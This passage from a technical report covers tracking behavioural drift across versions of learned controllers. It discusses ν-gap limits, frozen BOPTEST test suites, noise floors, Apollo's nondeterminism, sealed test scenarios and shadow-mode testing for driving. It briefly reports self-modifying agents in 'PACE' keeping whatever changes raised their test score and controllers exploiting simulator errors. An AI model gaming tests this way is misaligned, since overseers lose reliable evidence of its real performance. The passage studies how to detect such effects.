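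The linearization misses most of the drift in the cooling example. If v30 adds 3.0 °C to every setpoint that v0 would choose, both versions react identically to small changes, and their ν-gap is zero. The ν-gap correctly indicates that v30 is no more likely than v0 to cause swings around the same operating point. However, the plant now runs at a warmer point, where it may respond differently.

Switching causes a similar problem. Suppose v0 starts a second chiller when the hall reaches 27 °C and v30 waits until 29 °C. Away from these thresholds, a small temperature change doesn't make either version switch the chiller, so the linearized versions match and the ν-gap is again zero. The linearization also doesn't capture repeated starting and stopping around a threshold.

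Checking the stability margin at a single operating point is rarely enough, even for conventional controllers. Steele and Vinnicombe (2002), in *ν-Gap Analysis of Stability Margin*, checked an aircraft's margin at many flight points. When they analyzed several control loops together, they found many extra violations well inside the range of normal flight. Small simultaneous errors in the loops' gain and timing were enough to cause instability, so these violations were not artifacts of a cautious test. Engineers of a cooling plant would likewise need to check the margin under different loads and weather, and to analyze the air and chiller controls together.

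Some methods avoid relying on one linearization. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) replaces a neural controller with a set of linear models, each valid in its own region and with a bound on its error. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) defines a related measure, the disk margin, for a whole neural controller on a linear plant. Engineers could use such a measure to record each version's margin directly instead of inferring it from the distance between versions. Control theorists have also extended gap metrics to nonlinear systems. However, Griggs, Lanzon and Anderson (2004) still saw a need for simple calculations in nonlinear and time-varying cases, and presented two methods for linear time-varying systems.

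Changes in the plant use up the same margin as changes in the controller. Suppose the margin starts at 0.40, the controller has moved by a ν-gap of 0.20, and new servers have moved the plant by 0.15. The general inequality then guarantees a margin of only about 0.06. The true plant is also never known exactly, and any error in the model reduces the guarantee in the same way. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* estimates the ν-gap between a model and the real plant from measurements.

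In a study of a neural policy, Wafi used the ν-gap to measure the distance between plants, not between versions of the policy. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to control a simulated process without delay, and Wafi then tested the fixed policy with delays of up to 300 seconds. The ν-gap from the plant without delay was 0.21 for a delay of 10 seconds, 0.42 for 25 seconds and 0.63 for 50 seconds. Without a separate method to compensate for the delay, the policy worked well only for delays below about 20 seconds.

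The study also reports a robustness figure of 0.79, but Wafi does not treat it as the policy's margin. If engineers had used it that way, a 50-second delay would have passed the test, even though the policy's performance had already deteriorated. This would not contradict the theorem, because a loop can be stable and still control poorly. The simulated valve also tended to stick, which the linear theory does not cover.

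### Comparing trajectories

*Trajectory conformance* measures how far apart the plant's states become when two controllers run it separately under the same conditions. It can detect a warmer setpoint or a later chiller start, which the linearized ν-gap misses. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) defines such a measure for two neural controllers on the same plant. To check conformance, the paper combines the controllers into one network and uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the states a system could reach.

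Engineers can also compare a single property of the trajectories, such as how long the plant takes to settle. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compared neural controllers of different sizes with a model predictive controller, which plans its actions by simulating their effects. The statistic for the difference in settling times was 0.98 for the smallest network, with 30 neurons per layer, and between 0.31 and 0.35 for the larger ones. This approach needs only sample runs, but controllers with matching settling times can still produce different temperatures along the way.

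Two studies used a fixed reference, which a check on divergence from a baseline would also use. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) requires a neural controller's output to stay close to that of a robust reference loop. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trained a network to imitate a fixed controller and limited how much their actions could differ. In 100 simulated runs of 15 seconds, the two controllers' trajectories stayed close and no run violated a constraint.

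Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead limited how much each policy update could increase the error of a learned plant model. They gave an example of the problem Anderson described, in which a policy that was safe while collecting data led to a new policy that could leave the safe region. Their method collects new data under each policy and recalculates the error bound before the next update, so safety and stability hold with a chosen probability in every round. The method does not limit how far later policies can move from the first.

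Their analysis also bounds how far two policies' trajectories can separate, based on the difference between the policies, but the bound grows exponentially with time. A bound that started at 0.1 °C and doubled every ten minutes would reach 6.4 °C after an hour. Such a bound can be useful for a short maneuver but uninformative for a plant that runs all year.

Another approach is to train only policies that are guaranteed to be stable. *React to Surprises* (2025) builds stability into the policy's structure, so the guarantee does not depend on the reward or the training data. *Distributed Control of Network Systems* (2025) does this for networked systems and proves that changes to the connections cannot make the system unstable, even with an untrained policy. With such policies, a series of updates could not make the system unstable as long as the plant met the method's assumptions. The updates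 could still make the hall 3.0 °C warmer, because a stable controller can hold the wrong temperature.

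## A frozen test suite for building controllers

Engineers can test whether a controller holds the right temperature by running it in a simulated building. The Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST) is an open-source collection of simulated buildings for testing controllers of heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) explained that researchers usually tested each new controller on a different building and against a different baseline, so nobody could compare the results. In one study they cite, good control practice used 67% less energy than poor practice, but only 12% less than average practice.

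BOPTEST's designers wanted to compare different kinds of controllers, but its fixed buildings, weather and scoring also make it suitable for comparing successive versions of one controller. A presentation by the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) lists replicability and low operational risk among the advantages of simulated buildings, and realism as the advantage of real ones.

### Buildings, test periods and scores

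Each BOPTEST test case contains a detailed physical model of one building, its equipment and a complete built-in controller. Weather, occupancy, energy prices and comfort limits come from fixed data files. The controller under test runs in a closed loop with the simulated building. It receives measurements and forecasts, and its commands replace some or all of the built-in controller's signals. BOPTEST then simulates the building up to the next control step, perhaps 15 minutes later, and returns new measurements.

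Each standard test period lasts two weeks, around a reference day picked from the year by a fixed rule. The peak heating day contains the year's highest 15-minute heating load. The typical heating day is the one whose peak heating load is at or just below the median of all the daily peaks. The mixed day maximizes H + C − |H − C|, where H and C are the day's total heating and cooling loads. This equals twice the smaller load, so both loads are substantial on the chosen day. Before each test, the built-in controller runs the building for a week so that every tested controller starts from the same conditions. Users can also choose constant, dynamic or highly dynamic electricity prices.

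BOPTEST calculates six core indicators: thermal discomfort, poor air quality, energy use, energy cost, carbon dioxide emissions and the controller's computing time. It measures thermal discomfort in kelvin-hours, the number of degrees outside the comfort limits multiplied by the hours spent there. A room that is two degrees too warm for three hours scores six kelvin-hours, as does a room that is six degrees too warm for one hour. In a building with several zones, the score is the average across them, so one badly overheated room can go unnoticed among ten comfortable ones. BOPTEST reports the indicators separately because owners and occupants differ on how much discomfort a saving is worth.

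Blum and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. They compared the built-in controller, which reacts to the current temperature, with a model predictive controller that received perfect forecasts. They ran nine variants of the predictive controller in two test periods under three price schemes. Its largest improvements were a 90.8% cut in discomfort and a 27.2% cut in cost, but the built-in controller was hard to beat on cost. Shorter control steps usually helped, while looking further ahead made little difference. Variable prices also had little effect, because fees and taxes made up €0.20 of the total price of about €0.25 per kilowatt-hour.

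Other researchers have since tested controllers on BOPTEST buildings. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) used three, two of them modified models from the BOPTEST Challenge, a competition. A score on a modified building cannot be compared with a score on the original, and the same problem can occur within one operator's records if the building model changes between tests.

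### What has to stay frozen

Version 0.8.0 of BOPTEST changed the equipment sizing and numerical behavior of a commercial building already in the suite. These changes alter benchmark results, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of project1-boptest*, a copy of the project's release notes. The project scheduled its public web service to switch to this version on July 2, 2025 (dhblum, 2025, *Notification of BOPTEST Web-Service Outage and Update to v0.8.0*). An operator who used the service to test controller v0 on that building in May and v30 in August would have measured the change in the simulator along with the change in the controller.

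To avoid this, engineers need to freeze everything that affects a score:

- The scenarios, including the building's starting state, weather, heat loads, prices and any equipment failures.
- The simulator build, including the building model, its software libraries, the equation solver and the solver's numerical tolerance. BOPTEST packages the simulator in a software container, so engineers can archive the whole container and run it on their own machines.
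- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the simulator's random events. Version 0.8.0 added forecast errors for outdoor temperature and sunlight, with a seed that reproduces them.
- The scoring code. BOPTEST calculates its indicators from data saved at fixed intervals, normally 30 seconds, so the scores do not depend on the solver's varying time steps.

The computing-time indicator also depends on the machine, so engineers must either keep the same machine or leave that indicator out. To rerun an earlier version such as v0, they need its weights, the code that prepares its inputs, and a record of its control step, which affected the scores in the Brussels house.

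Engineers should also save the full record of simulated temperatures, power use and control signals. They can use it to find differences between versions with equal scores and to calculate new scores for old versions. For example, BOPTEST added an indicator for peak electricity demand in version 0.3.0, and engineers with saved power readings could calculate it for every earlier run.

If engineers have to replace the simulator, for example to correct an error in it, they can run v0 on both the old and new builds. Suppose v0 scores 10 kelvin-hours on the old build and 12 on the new one, and v30 scores 13 on the new one. Comparing v30's score with v0's old score would show a rise of 3 kelvin-hours, but only 1 comes from the controller and the other 2 come from the simulator. Rerunning all the archived versions on the new build is safer still, because a correction may affect some versions more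 than others.

### Finding the noise floor

Engineers first run v0 twice with the same seeds. If the simulator is deterministic, the two runs match exactly. If they differ, something is still uncontrolled, and the engineers need to find it or measure its effect.

Engineers then run v0 with many different seeds to measure how much its score varies by chance. Suppose the discomfort score in one scenario has a standard deviation of 1.0 kelvin-hour across seeds. If they run v0 and v30 on 20 separate seeds each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.32 kelvin-hour. If both versions run on the same 20 seeds, a hard seed usually raises both scores, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions' scores, the standard error falls to 0.10 kelvin-hour.

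Testing with a single seed would give a noise floor of zero, but the results could still be misleading. In closed loop, a tiny change in one action can determine whether a chiller starts just before or just after a surge in load, after which the two runs diverge. The difference is real for that seed but may reverse with another.

### Why driving tests vary between runs

Driving simulators are harder to freeze. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. In 4 of 20 runs of one simulated scenario, the same version of Apollo cut off a car waiting at a traffic light and hit it. If engineers ran v0 and an identical v1 once each on such a scenario, exactly one would collide about 32% of the time. Distinguishing a 20% collision rate from a 30% rate would take about 290 runs of each version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

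The planner, the module that chooses the car's path, produced the same path when given the same inputs. The variation came from when its inputs arrived. The modules that locate the car, detect obstacles and predict their movement each run at their own pace and send messages over a shared channel. When the planner starts a calculation, it uses the latest messages it has received. Small delays, which vary with the hardware and software, change which messages it uses and therefore which path it chooses. A different path then changes what the car meets afterward.

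The researchers used eight test generators to produce 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. They then ran each collision scenario nine more times. Between 564 and 598 of the collisions recurred in each rerun, but only 471 recurred in all nine.

To get repeatable tests, Huai and colleagues recorded the messages and reconstructed the planner's inputs afterward. For each recorded path, their software, DeFT, looks for the set of messages the planner was probably using. It excludes messages sent after the planner's estimated start time, favors recent ones, and never uses a message older than the one used for the previous path. Because the planner carries information from one calculation to the next, DeFT runs it on these inputs in order, then checks whether the resulting paths match the recorded ones.

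DeFT exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 recorded paths, while rerunning the scenarios reproduced only about 1,100 on average. It also reproduced the faulty path behind all 658 collisions every time. Recording the planner's inputs directly would be simpler, but it slowed the planner by about 23%, which could have changed the outcomes. DeFT runs after the drive has finished and took about 52 milliseconds per calculation.

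With such recordings, engineers could give v0 and v30 identical inputs and attribute any difference in their paths to the planner. But this comparison is open-loop. DeFT considers a fault gone when the planner no longer reproduces the faulty path, even though the new path could also end in a collision. The researchers do not claim to have made whole-system tests deterministic. A record of driving versions therefore needs repeated closed-loop runs as well as replayed inputs.

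### Scoring each version against two others

For each scenario and indicator, engineers subtract the previous version's score from the new version's, then separately subtract v0's score from the new version's. Suppose retraining has gradually improved how the cooling controller handles hot weather but left less cooling in reserve. The table shows kelvin-hours above the servers' temperature limit, so lower is better.

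| Scenario | v0 | v29 | v30 | v30 minus v29 | v30 minus v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Two ordinary weeks in March | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Hot days and cold nights | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Failed chiller | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | +0.2 | +4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The average has not changed since v0. If the noise floor is 0.3 kelvin-hours in each scenario, no scenario shows a detectable change from v29. Overheating in the failed-chiller scenario has tripled since v0, but only the comparison with v0 in that scenario shows this.

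Scoring each scenario separately produces more false alarms. A suite with 50 scenarios and six indicators gives 300 differences from v0 for each version. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 15 will look significant even when nothing has changed. Engineers can name a few critical scenarios in advance, such as the failed chiller, and rerun any other apparent regression on new seeds before acting on it.

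### Choosing scenarios that remain informative

BOPTEST's rules for choosing test periods have the advantage of not depending on the controller under test. But they select periods by heating and cooling load, and a chiller can fail on any day, so engineers have to add such cases from failure records and hazard analyses.

They can also search by computer for situations where a controller fails. Most search methods look for failures of one policy, and those cases may be easy for the next version or impossible for any. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a group of policies to select cases. Each case has a starting state and a random key that fixes all later chance events. The method rejects any case that every policy fails, because it may be unsolvable, and scores the rest by the share of policies that fail.

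The method keeps the cases varied by sorting them into a grid and saving only the hardest in each cell. One axis measures how differently the policies behave when started from a given case, and the other measures how confident they are in their choice of action.

The researchers trained more than 100 policies for each of four small video games. They used 15 policies to select test cases and another 20 to evaluate the resulting suites, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They compared these group-selected suites with suites built from one policy's failures. With one source of candidate cases, the evaluation policies' failure rates were higher on the group-selected suites by about 23 percentage points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout, 14 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. With another source, the differences were about 5, 17, 10 and 6 points. Adding policies to the selecting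 group made the suites harder, but with diminishing returns. In the single-policy suites, the share of cases that the researchers could confirm as solvable ranged from about 40% to 90%.

Without the grid, a suite of the 2,500 hardest Asterix cases had a 95% failure rate across the evaluation policies, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. Such a suite mostly measures how closely a new version resembles that policy. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across policies. The grid also raised the number of distinct situations per case in Space Invaders from about 2 to 31, although the number fell slightly in Breakout.

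These were short tests in simple games, and the policies all came from the same training algorithm. For a cooling plant, the selecting group could include v0, several later versions, the conventional controller and a predictive controller with perfect forecasts. The predictive controller would help identify which cases are solvable, since perhaps no controller can keep the servers within their limit if both chillers fail on the hottest day of the year.

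A test suite for comparing versions also needs cases that would be discarded if cases were selected by difficulty. A case that every current policy passes gets a difficulty score of zero, but it can reveal that a later version has lost an ability the earlier ones had. The suite also needs ordinary operating periods, because hard cases alone do not show how often a controller fails in normal use.

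### Tuning to the test

Developers who see the suite's scores will use them to choose between candidates, which makes the scores less reliable. Suppose 100 candidates are all as good as v0 on average, but each does a little better in some situations and a little worse in others. If a candidate's difference from v0 has a standard deviation of 2 kelvin-hours across scenarios, its average difference over 50 independent scenarios has a standard error of 0.28 kelvin-hours. The top-scoring candidate will typically appear about 0.7 kelvin-hours better than v0, but this advantage will vanish on new scenarios. Fixed seeds don't prevent this, because the error comes from the choice of scenarios and not from variation between runs.

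The problem gets worse when developers use each result to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, and the ordinary formulas for sampling error do not account for it. The self-modifying agents in *PACE* made the same mistake when they kept every change that raised their test score.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy, the *Ladder mechanism*, for machine-learning competitions with public leaderboards. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by more than a set step, and it rounds the score it reports, so developers can't pursue small chance improvements. Suppose the best reported discomfort is 20 kelvin-hours and the step is 1. The leaderboard still reports 20 if a candidate scores 19.4, but reports 19 if it scores 18.7.

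In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. But this guarantee assumes that the organizers drew the test cases at random from one population, and halving the error takes roughly eight times as many cases. The guarantee is therefore weak for a suite of 50 chosen scenarios. The Ladder also returns the same result for a slightly worse candidate as for a disastrous one, so reviewers still need the full scores.

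A simpler protection is to divide the scenarios at random into an open part, which developers can use freely, and a sealed part, which a separate team runs only before a release. If v30 beats v0 by 2.0 kelvin-hours on the open part but by only 0.3 on the sealed part, most of the gain probably came from tuning to the test. Each release decision reveals a little about the sealed part, so reviewers who reuse it also need a statistical correction. The team can also open some of the sealed scenarios each year and replace them with new ones, running v0 on the replacements to keep the baseline comparison intact.

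Power-grid competitions have worked this way. The French transmission operator RTE developed Grid2Op, an open-source simulator in which a controller switches connections and adjusts generators to prevent a blackout. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions use Grid2Op, and their organizers ranked controllers on scenarios that participants could not see.

BOPTEST relies on its users to keep training and test data apart. Blum and colleagues ask developers not to train on the test periods, but anyone can simulate those weeks. Each building originally came with only one year of weather data, and Blum and colleagues suggest adding other weather files and reserving some for testing. These files could also be used in a sealed part of the test suite.

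Sealed scenarios cannot reveal a controller that exploits errors in the simulator, because they contain the same errors. In the Brussels house, the predictive controller saved money by running the heat pump at full load for shorter periods. Blum and colleagues point out that the model left out start-up losses and a minimum running time, both of which would penalize frequent starts and stops. The risk is greater when developers also train on the simulator. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) used the same simulated buildings to generate training data and to test the resulting controllers. Engineers can look for such errors by running important scenarios on a second, independently built simulator, and by comparing the original simulator's predictions with measurements from the real plant.

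### When the plant outgrows the suite

Once the operator of the cooling plant installs denser servers, the old test scenarios simulate too little heat, and a controller could pass every test and still fail in the real hall. Similarly, a driving suite could detect a release that drives past stopped school buses, as Waymo's August 2025 release did, only if one of its scenarios included a stopped school bus.

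If engineers edit the old scenarios to keep them current, they break the comparison with earlier versions. They can instead add a new, dated suite and keep running the old one. BOPTEST has mostly grown this way, adding a five-zone building in version 0.3.0, an apartment in 0.4.0 and a small office in 0.7.0. The exception is the commercial building, which the project changed in version 0.8.0 without renaming it. An operator with a long record would do better to give the revised building a new name and keep both.

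Suppose the operator of the cooling plant built one suite in 2026 and another in 2029, after the new servers arrived. The engineers run v0 and all the later versions on both. The 2026 suite shows how much the controller's behavior has changed under the original conditions, and the 2029 suite shows whether it suits the present plant. A version can do worse on the older suite for a good reason. For example, one that has learned to supply colder air for the denser servers will use more electricity than v0 on the 2026 suite, which doesn't need the extra cooling. Engineers should record and explain that increase, but it need not block the release.

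The first approved controller, v0, may let the servers overheat on the 2029 suite. Almost any later version will then look like an improvement, and v0 will no longer be a standard for acceptable performance. Engineers therefore also need fixed limits on server temperature and recovery time for that suite.

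## Shadow-mode comparison in automated driving

Shadow mode lets engineers compare two versions in everyday traffic, including situations that no scenario suite contains. Developers of automated driving have used it for about a decade to compare software with human drivers and to test candidate versions. They can also use it to measure how much the current release's behavior differs from v0's.

### How shadow mode came into driving

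Wachenfeld (2017), in *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, calculated how far an automated car would have to drive to show statistically that it is safe. In Germany in 2013, vehicles covered an average of 231.8 million km between fatal accidents. An automated car would have to drive about 695 million km without a fatal accident to rule out, at the 5% level, that it is more dangerous than average traffic. A car twice as safe as average traffic would need about 2.3 billion km for a 50% chance of passing, because even a safe car will probably have some fatal accidents over such distances. Wachenfeld adds that any change to the system would require driving the whole distance again. Thirty updates at 2.3 billion km each would take about 70 billion km, nearly a tenth of what all vehicles in Germany drove in a year.

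Wachenfeld and Winner, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO) as a way to collect test distance safely. As Wang (2021) describes in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a human or an earlier automated system drives the real car while a virtual automated car runs in shadow mode. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, implemented the method and suggested using it in customers' cars to speed up testing. They demonstrated it on two simulated cases and one real one, too few to estimate what share of dangerous situations it would find.

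Tesla announced its own shadow mode for Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, in October 2016. The trade news site Teslarati reported that the software would log when Autopilot would have acted and compare this with what really happened. Earlier that year, a Tesla had crashed after neither the driver nor Autopilot detected a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016) reports that Tesla wanted statistics on the software's false positives and false negatives to convince customers and regulators that it was safe.

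A shadow-mode log gives better evidence about false positives than about false negatives. If Autopilot would have braked but the driver carries on safely, the braking would have been unnecessary. If the driver brakes and Autopilot would not have, nobody can tell whether Autopilot would have braked a moment later and still stopped in time.

Developers can also train on shadow-mode data. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow mode as a way to build training signals from human drivers' decisions. Training on the logged disagreements will probably reduce them, but the disagreement rate is then no longer an independent test. The same is true of a scenario-suite score after developers have tuned the controller to that suite.

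Other researchers built hardware, the *Shadow System*, to compare a car's steering with its driver's. It records the commands of the human and the automated system separately. *Validation of vehicles with automated features through the detection of behavioral differences* (2023) explains that, within a defined safety range, neither set of commands affects the other, and the human can take over at any time. *Identifying real-world problems with automated vehicles by detecting behavioral differences* (2023) describes a special steering wheel that measures the human's movements independently of the car's. The researchers treat the human as the reference and look for critical situations where the automated system behaves differently.

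Tesla's recent documents describe comparisons made while the software controls the car. *Article 39*, a web page supporting Tesla's requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, covers nearly two billion miles driven in 2025 with FSD (Supervised), the company's current driving software. It reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency brakings and 83% to 95% fewer harsh accelerations than in manually driven Teslas. These are Tesla's own figures. Because drivers choose when to switch the software on, the comparison's reliability depends on how well it accounts for differences in roads and weather.

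Tesla also learns from drivers who take over. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*, a copy of Tesla's 2026 release notes, lists improvements trained on rare events from the fleet and a request for drivers to select a reason after they intervene. Takeovers capture only those disagreements with the version in control that are strong enough to make the human act. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also monitors its cars in service. Comparisons with human driving and counts of takeovers can reveal problems in the current release, but they don't measure how it differs from v0.

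### Which policy runs in shadow

The meaning of a disagreement rate depends on which policy is in control and which runs in shadow.

| In shadow | In control | What the disagreement rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate v31 | Current release v30 | Step divergence |
| Candidate v31 | Human driver | Difference from human driving |
| Reference policy v0 | Each later release in turn | Baseline divergence on current traffic |

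Just before an update, engineers can run the candidate version in shadow mode, on the same inputs as the current release, to find situations where the update would change the car's behavior. *VEHICLE SOFTWARE SHADOW MODE TESTING* (2024), a European patent, describes how to do this efficiently by choosing routes past places where earlier vehicles met critical situations. Each comparison covers only the current release and its candidate, so it doesn't show how changes add up over several releases.

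Two versions can score similarly against human drivers and still behave very differently from each other. Suppose v0 and v30 each disagree with human drivers in 3% of the same set of situations. The two versions behave identically across the set if they disagree with the humans in the same situations and in the same way, but they disagree with each other in 6% of it if those situations don't overlap. Human drivers are also a less stable reference than they seem, since a fleet's customers in 2029 are not the same people as in 2026 and may drive differently.

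Only a shadow comparison with a fixed reference policy measures how far the current controller has diverged from the baseline on today's traffic. Suppose electric scooters became common after v0 was approved, and v30 passes them much closer than v0 would. Tests on the original scenario suite can't detect this because the suite contains no scooters. Comparing v30 with v29 won't detect it either if the passing distance shrank by only a few centimeters per update. If v0 runs in shadow mode while v30 drives, engineers can compare the two directly each time the car passes a scooter.

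The log still reflects changes in both the software and the traffic. If neither v0 nor v30 changes for a year but their disagreement rate rises from 2.0 to 2.6 per 1,000 km, something other than the two policies must have caused the rise. As with the cooling plant, engineers can separate the two effects by rerunning the versions on inputs saved from each year.

v0 does not have to run in the car. Engineers can store the car's sensor data and run v0 on it later in a data center. This gives the same open-loop comparison without using the car's computer, but somebody has to choose which data to keep. If the car saves only the moments when its driver intervened, the engineers will miss every situation in which v0 would have acted differently and the driver noticed nothing.

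### From recorded actions to a rate

Engineers first have to give both policies the same inputs and prevent the shadow policy from moving the car. The German research vehicle in *EDGAR* (2023) has a mode that electronically disconnects the steering and brakes while the sensors and computers run normally. Timing is harder to control. Small message delays can change a planner's path, as they did in Apollo, so engineers need to log which messages each policy used. They can measure the noise floor by running a second copy of v30 in shadow behind v30.

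Engineers next align the actions in time. If v0 would start braking for a red light 0.4 seconds before v30, and both policies produce ten outputs per second, a comparison of simultaneous outputs would count four disagreements even though both versions made the same decision. Engineers can instead match actions that occur within, for example, one second of each other and record the delay separately. The delay still matters because a car at 15 m/s travels six meters in 0.4 seconds. They can also compare where each version plans to be three seconds later, since a difference in planned position matters more than a brief difference in steering angle.

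A threshold then determines which differences count as disagreements. It must be above the noise floor but low enough to catch differences that matter, such as half a meter in the distance to a cyclist. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test criteria must be objective and results reproducible. For a long series of versions, this means fixing the threshold before the comparison and saving the raw differences, so that engineers can recalculate old rates if they later change the threshold. They also need to combine consecutive disagreeing outputs into one event, because at ten outputs per second, a five-second disagreement would otherwise count fifty times.

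Most disagreements will be harmless, such as a slightly different speed on an empty road. Engineers therefore sort them by severity, for example by whether one of the planned paths would come close to another road user. VAAFO does this with a *criticality index* and saves a recording when the situation meets set trigger conditions. A ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, preserves the seconds before the trigger. Severity doesn't show which version was right, since v0 may have been about to make a mistake that later training corrected. Reviewers can judge this more fairly if they don't know which version planned each path.

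Engineers divide the number of events by the distance or time driven. The choice affects comparisons between different kinds of traffic. One disagreement per 1,000 km is one every 50 hours in a city at 20 km/h, but one every 10 hours on a motorway at 100 km/h.

A rate also needs a range of uncertainty. Suppose engineers find five severe disagreements between v0 and v30 in one million km. Under the Poisson distribution, which Wachenfeld uses for accidents, a 90% interval for the true rate runs from about 2.0 to 10.5 per million km. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as 3.0 per million km, at 95% confidence. These estimates are precise enough to detect a large change, but certifying that a rate is below a stated limit can take much more driving.

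The calculation assumes that disagreements are independent. If three of the five happened at the same roadworks, the real uncertainty is larger. Engineers can allow for this by treating each location or each day as a single unit when they calculate the interval. Route selection also distorts the rate, because routes that pass known trouble spots reveal more disagreements per kilometer. Engineers have to weight the results by how often ordinary trips pass such places before reporting a rate for the whole fleet.

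### Actions without consequences

Because shadow mode is open-loop, the shadow policy's later inputs can come from situations it would never have reached. For example, suppose v30 is driving at 10 m/s toward a delivery van stopped in its lane 30 meters ahead, and it moves into the oncoming lane to pass. v0, in shadow, would brake at 2 m/s² and stop behind the van after five seconds, having traveled 25 meters.

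After 3.5 seconds, the real car has traveled 35 meters and is beside the van in the oncoming lane. Under v0, it would have traveled about 23 meters and would still be in its own lane, slowing down. But v0 is now receiving inputs from the oncoming lane, where the sensible action is to finish passing and move back in, so it may well choose the same action as v30. The log then records a few seconds of disagreement followed by agreement. If v0 had been in control, the car might have waited behind the van for another half a minute, and a driver behind might have tried to overtake it.

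The log can also exaggerate the difference. v0 may never have driven in the oncoming lane beside a van, and might respond by braking as hard as possible. The log would then contain a severe disagreement that arose only because v30 had put the car somewhere v0 would have avoided. Engineers who count both the original choice and the emergency braking would count one difference twice.

Shadow mode doesn't show how small errors would accumulate, because the version in control keeps the car on course. Suppose v0, running in shadow mode, would hold the car's heading half a degree too far to the left. At 20 m/s, the car would drift sideways by about 17 cm per second, or almost 90 cm in five seconds. Because another version is driving, the car stays in the middle of its lane, and every logged difference is only half a degree. v0 might have corrected the drift if it had been driving, but there is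 no way to tell from the log.

### Offline errors and failures on the road

Researchers have tested how well a driving network's errors on recorded images predict how it drives when in control. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella summarize two earlier studies. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found no correlation in a simulator between these offline errors and driving quality, and two networks with similar errors could drive very differently. In 2020, Haq and colleagues found many simulated drives in which the car left its lane although its average steering error was acceptable. They concluded that errors had accumulated during the drive in a way that offline testing could not show.

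In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2020 comparison with a different way of matching images. They tested two lane-keeping networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on a simulated track and on a real 11-meter loop with a radio-controlled car. For each network and track, they used 18 scenarios in which the camera images were distorted, such as by added fog, and the car left the track, and 18 normal scenarios in which it stayed on. The offline test counted a failure if the network's steering differed from a human driver's by at least 0.1 on average, equivalent to 2.5° in the 2020 study.

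In simulation, the offline test and the actual drive produced the same verdict in 94% of scenarios for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the real track, the figures were 83% and 86%, although the counts in the paper's table give 81% for Chauffeur. Some false alarms on the real track occurred because the network and the human drove differently, though both drove safely. In one case, the network began steering left a few images before the human.

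The choice of images accounted for much of the difference. Stocco and colleagues used only the three seconds before the car left the track, and compared each image with the most similar one from a human's drive. When they instead averaged the error over whole drives, as Haq and colleagues had, the offline test missed far more failures in simulation. By the counts in their table, it missed 11 of 18 for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur.

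Stocco and colleagues see their results as strong support for offline testing, but the high agreement rates don't apply directly to shadow mode. The network under test was steering when the car recorded the images, so the images included positions that the network's own errors had led to. A shadow policy's inputs come from a car that another driver keeps on the road. Engineers also can't select the three seconds before a shadow policy's failure, because the policy doesn't control the car and so can't make it fail.

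In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues again found a gap between the two kinds of test when they compared planners on nuPlan, a larger benchmark built from recorded city driving. The planner that best matched the recorded human paths drove poorly in closed loop, while a mostly rule-based planner that drove well matched them poorly. A low disagreement rate with a human driver is therefore weak evidence that a candidate can drive. A disagreement rate measured against v0 has the more modest purpose of showing engineers where behavior has changed, so they can investigate what the change would lead to.

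### Simulating what would have happened

Engineers can investigate each disagreement by continuing it in a simulator. They copy the scene from the moment v0 and v30 first differ, run it for perhaps ten seconds with v0 in control, and run it again with v30. In the delivery-van example, they would see one car wait and the other pass, and could compare how close each came to other road users.

The simulator needs a model of how other people react. In the recording, an oncoming driver may have slowed down to let v30 pass. If the simulated car repeats that movement while v0 waits, it slows down for no reason. If v0 passes later than v30 did, the simulated car may hit v0, although a real driver would have braked. Errors like these grow with the length of the simulation. NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark from Dauner and colleagues, limits its simulations to four seconds and keeps other road users on their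 recorded paths. Its scores matched closed-loop driving better than distance from the human path did, but four seconds is too short to show v0's half-minute wait.

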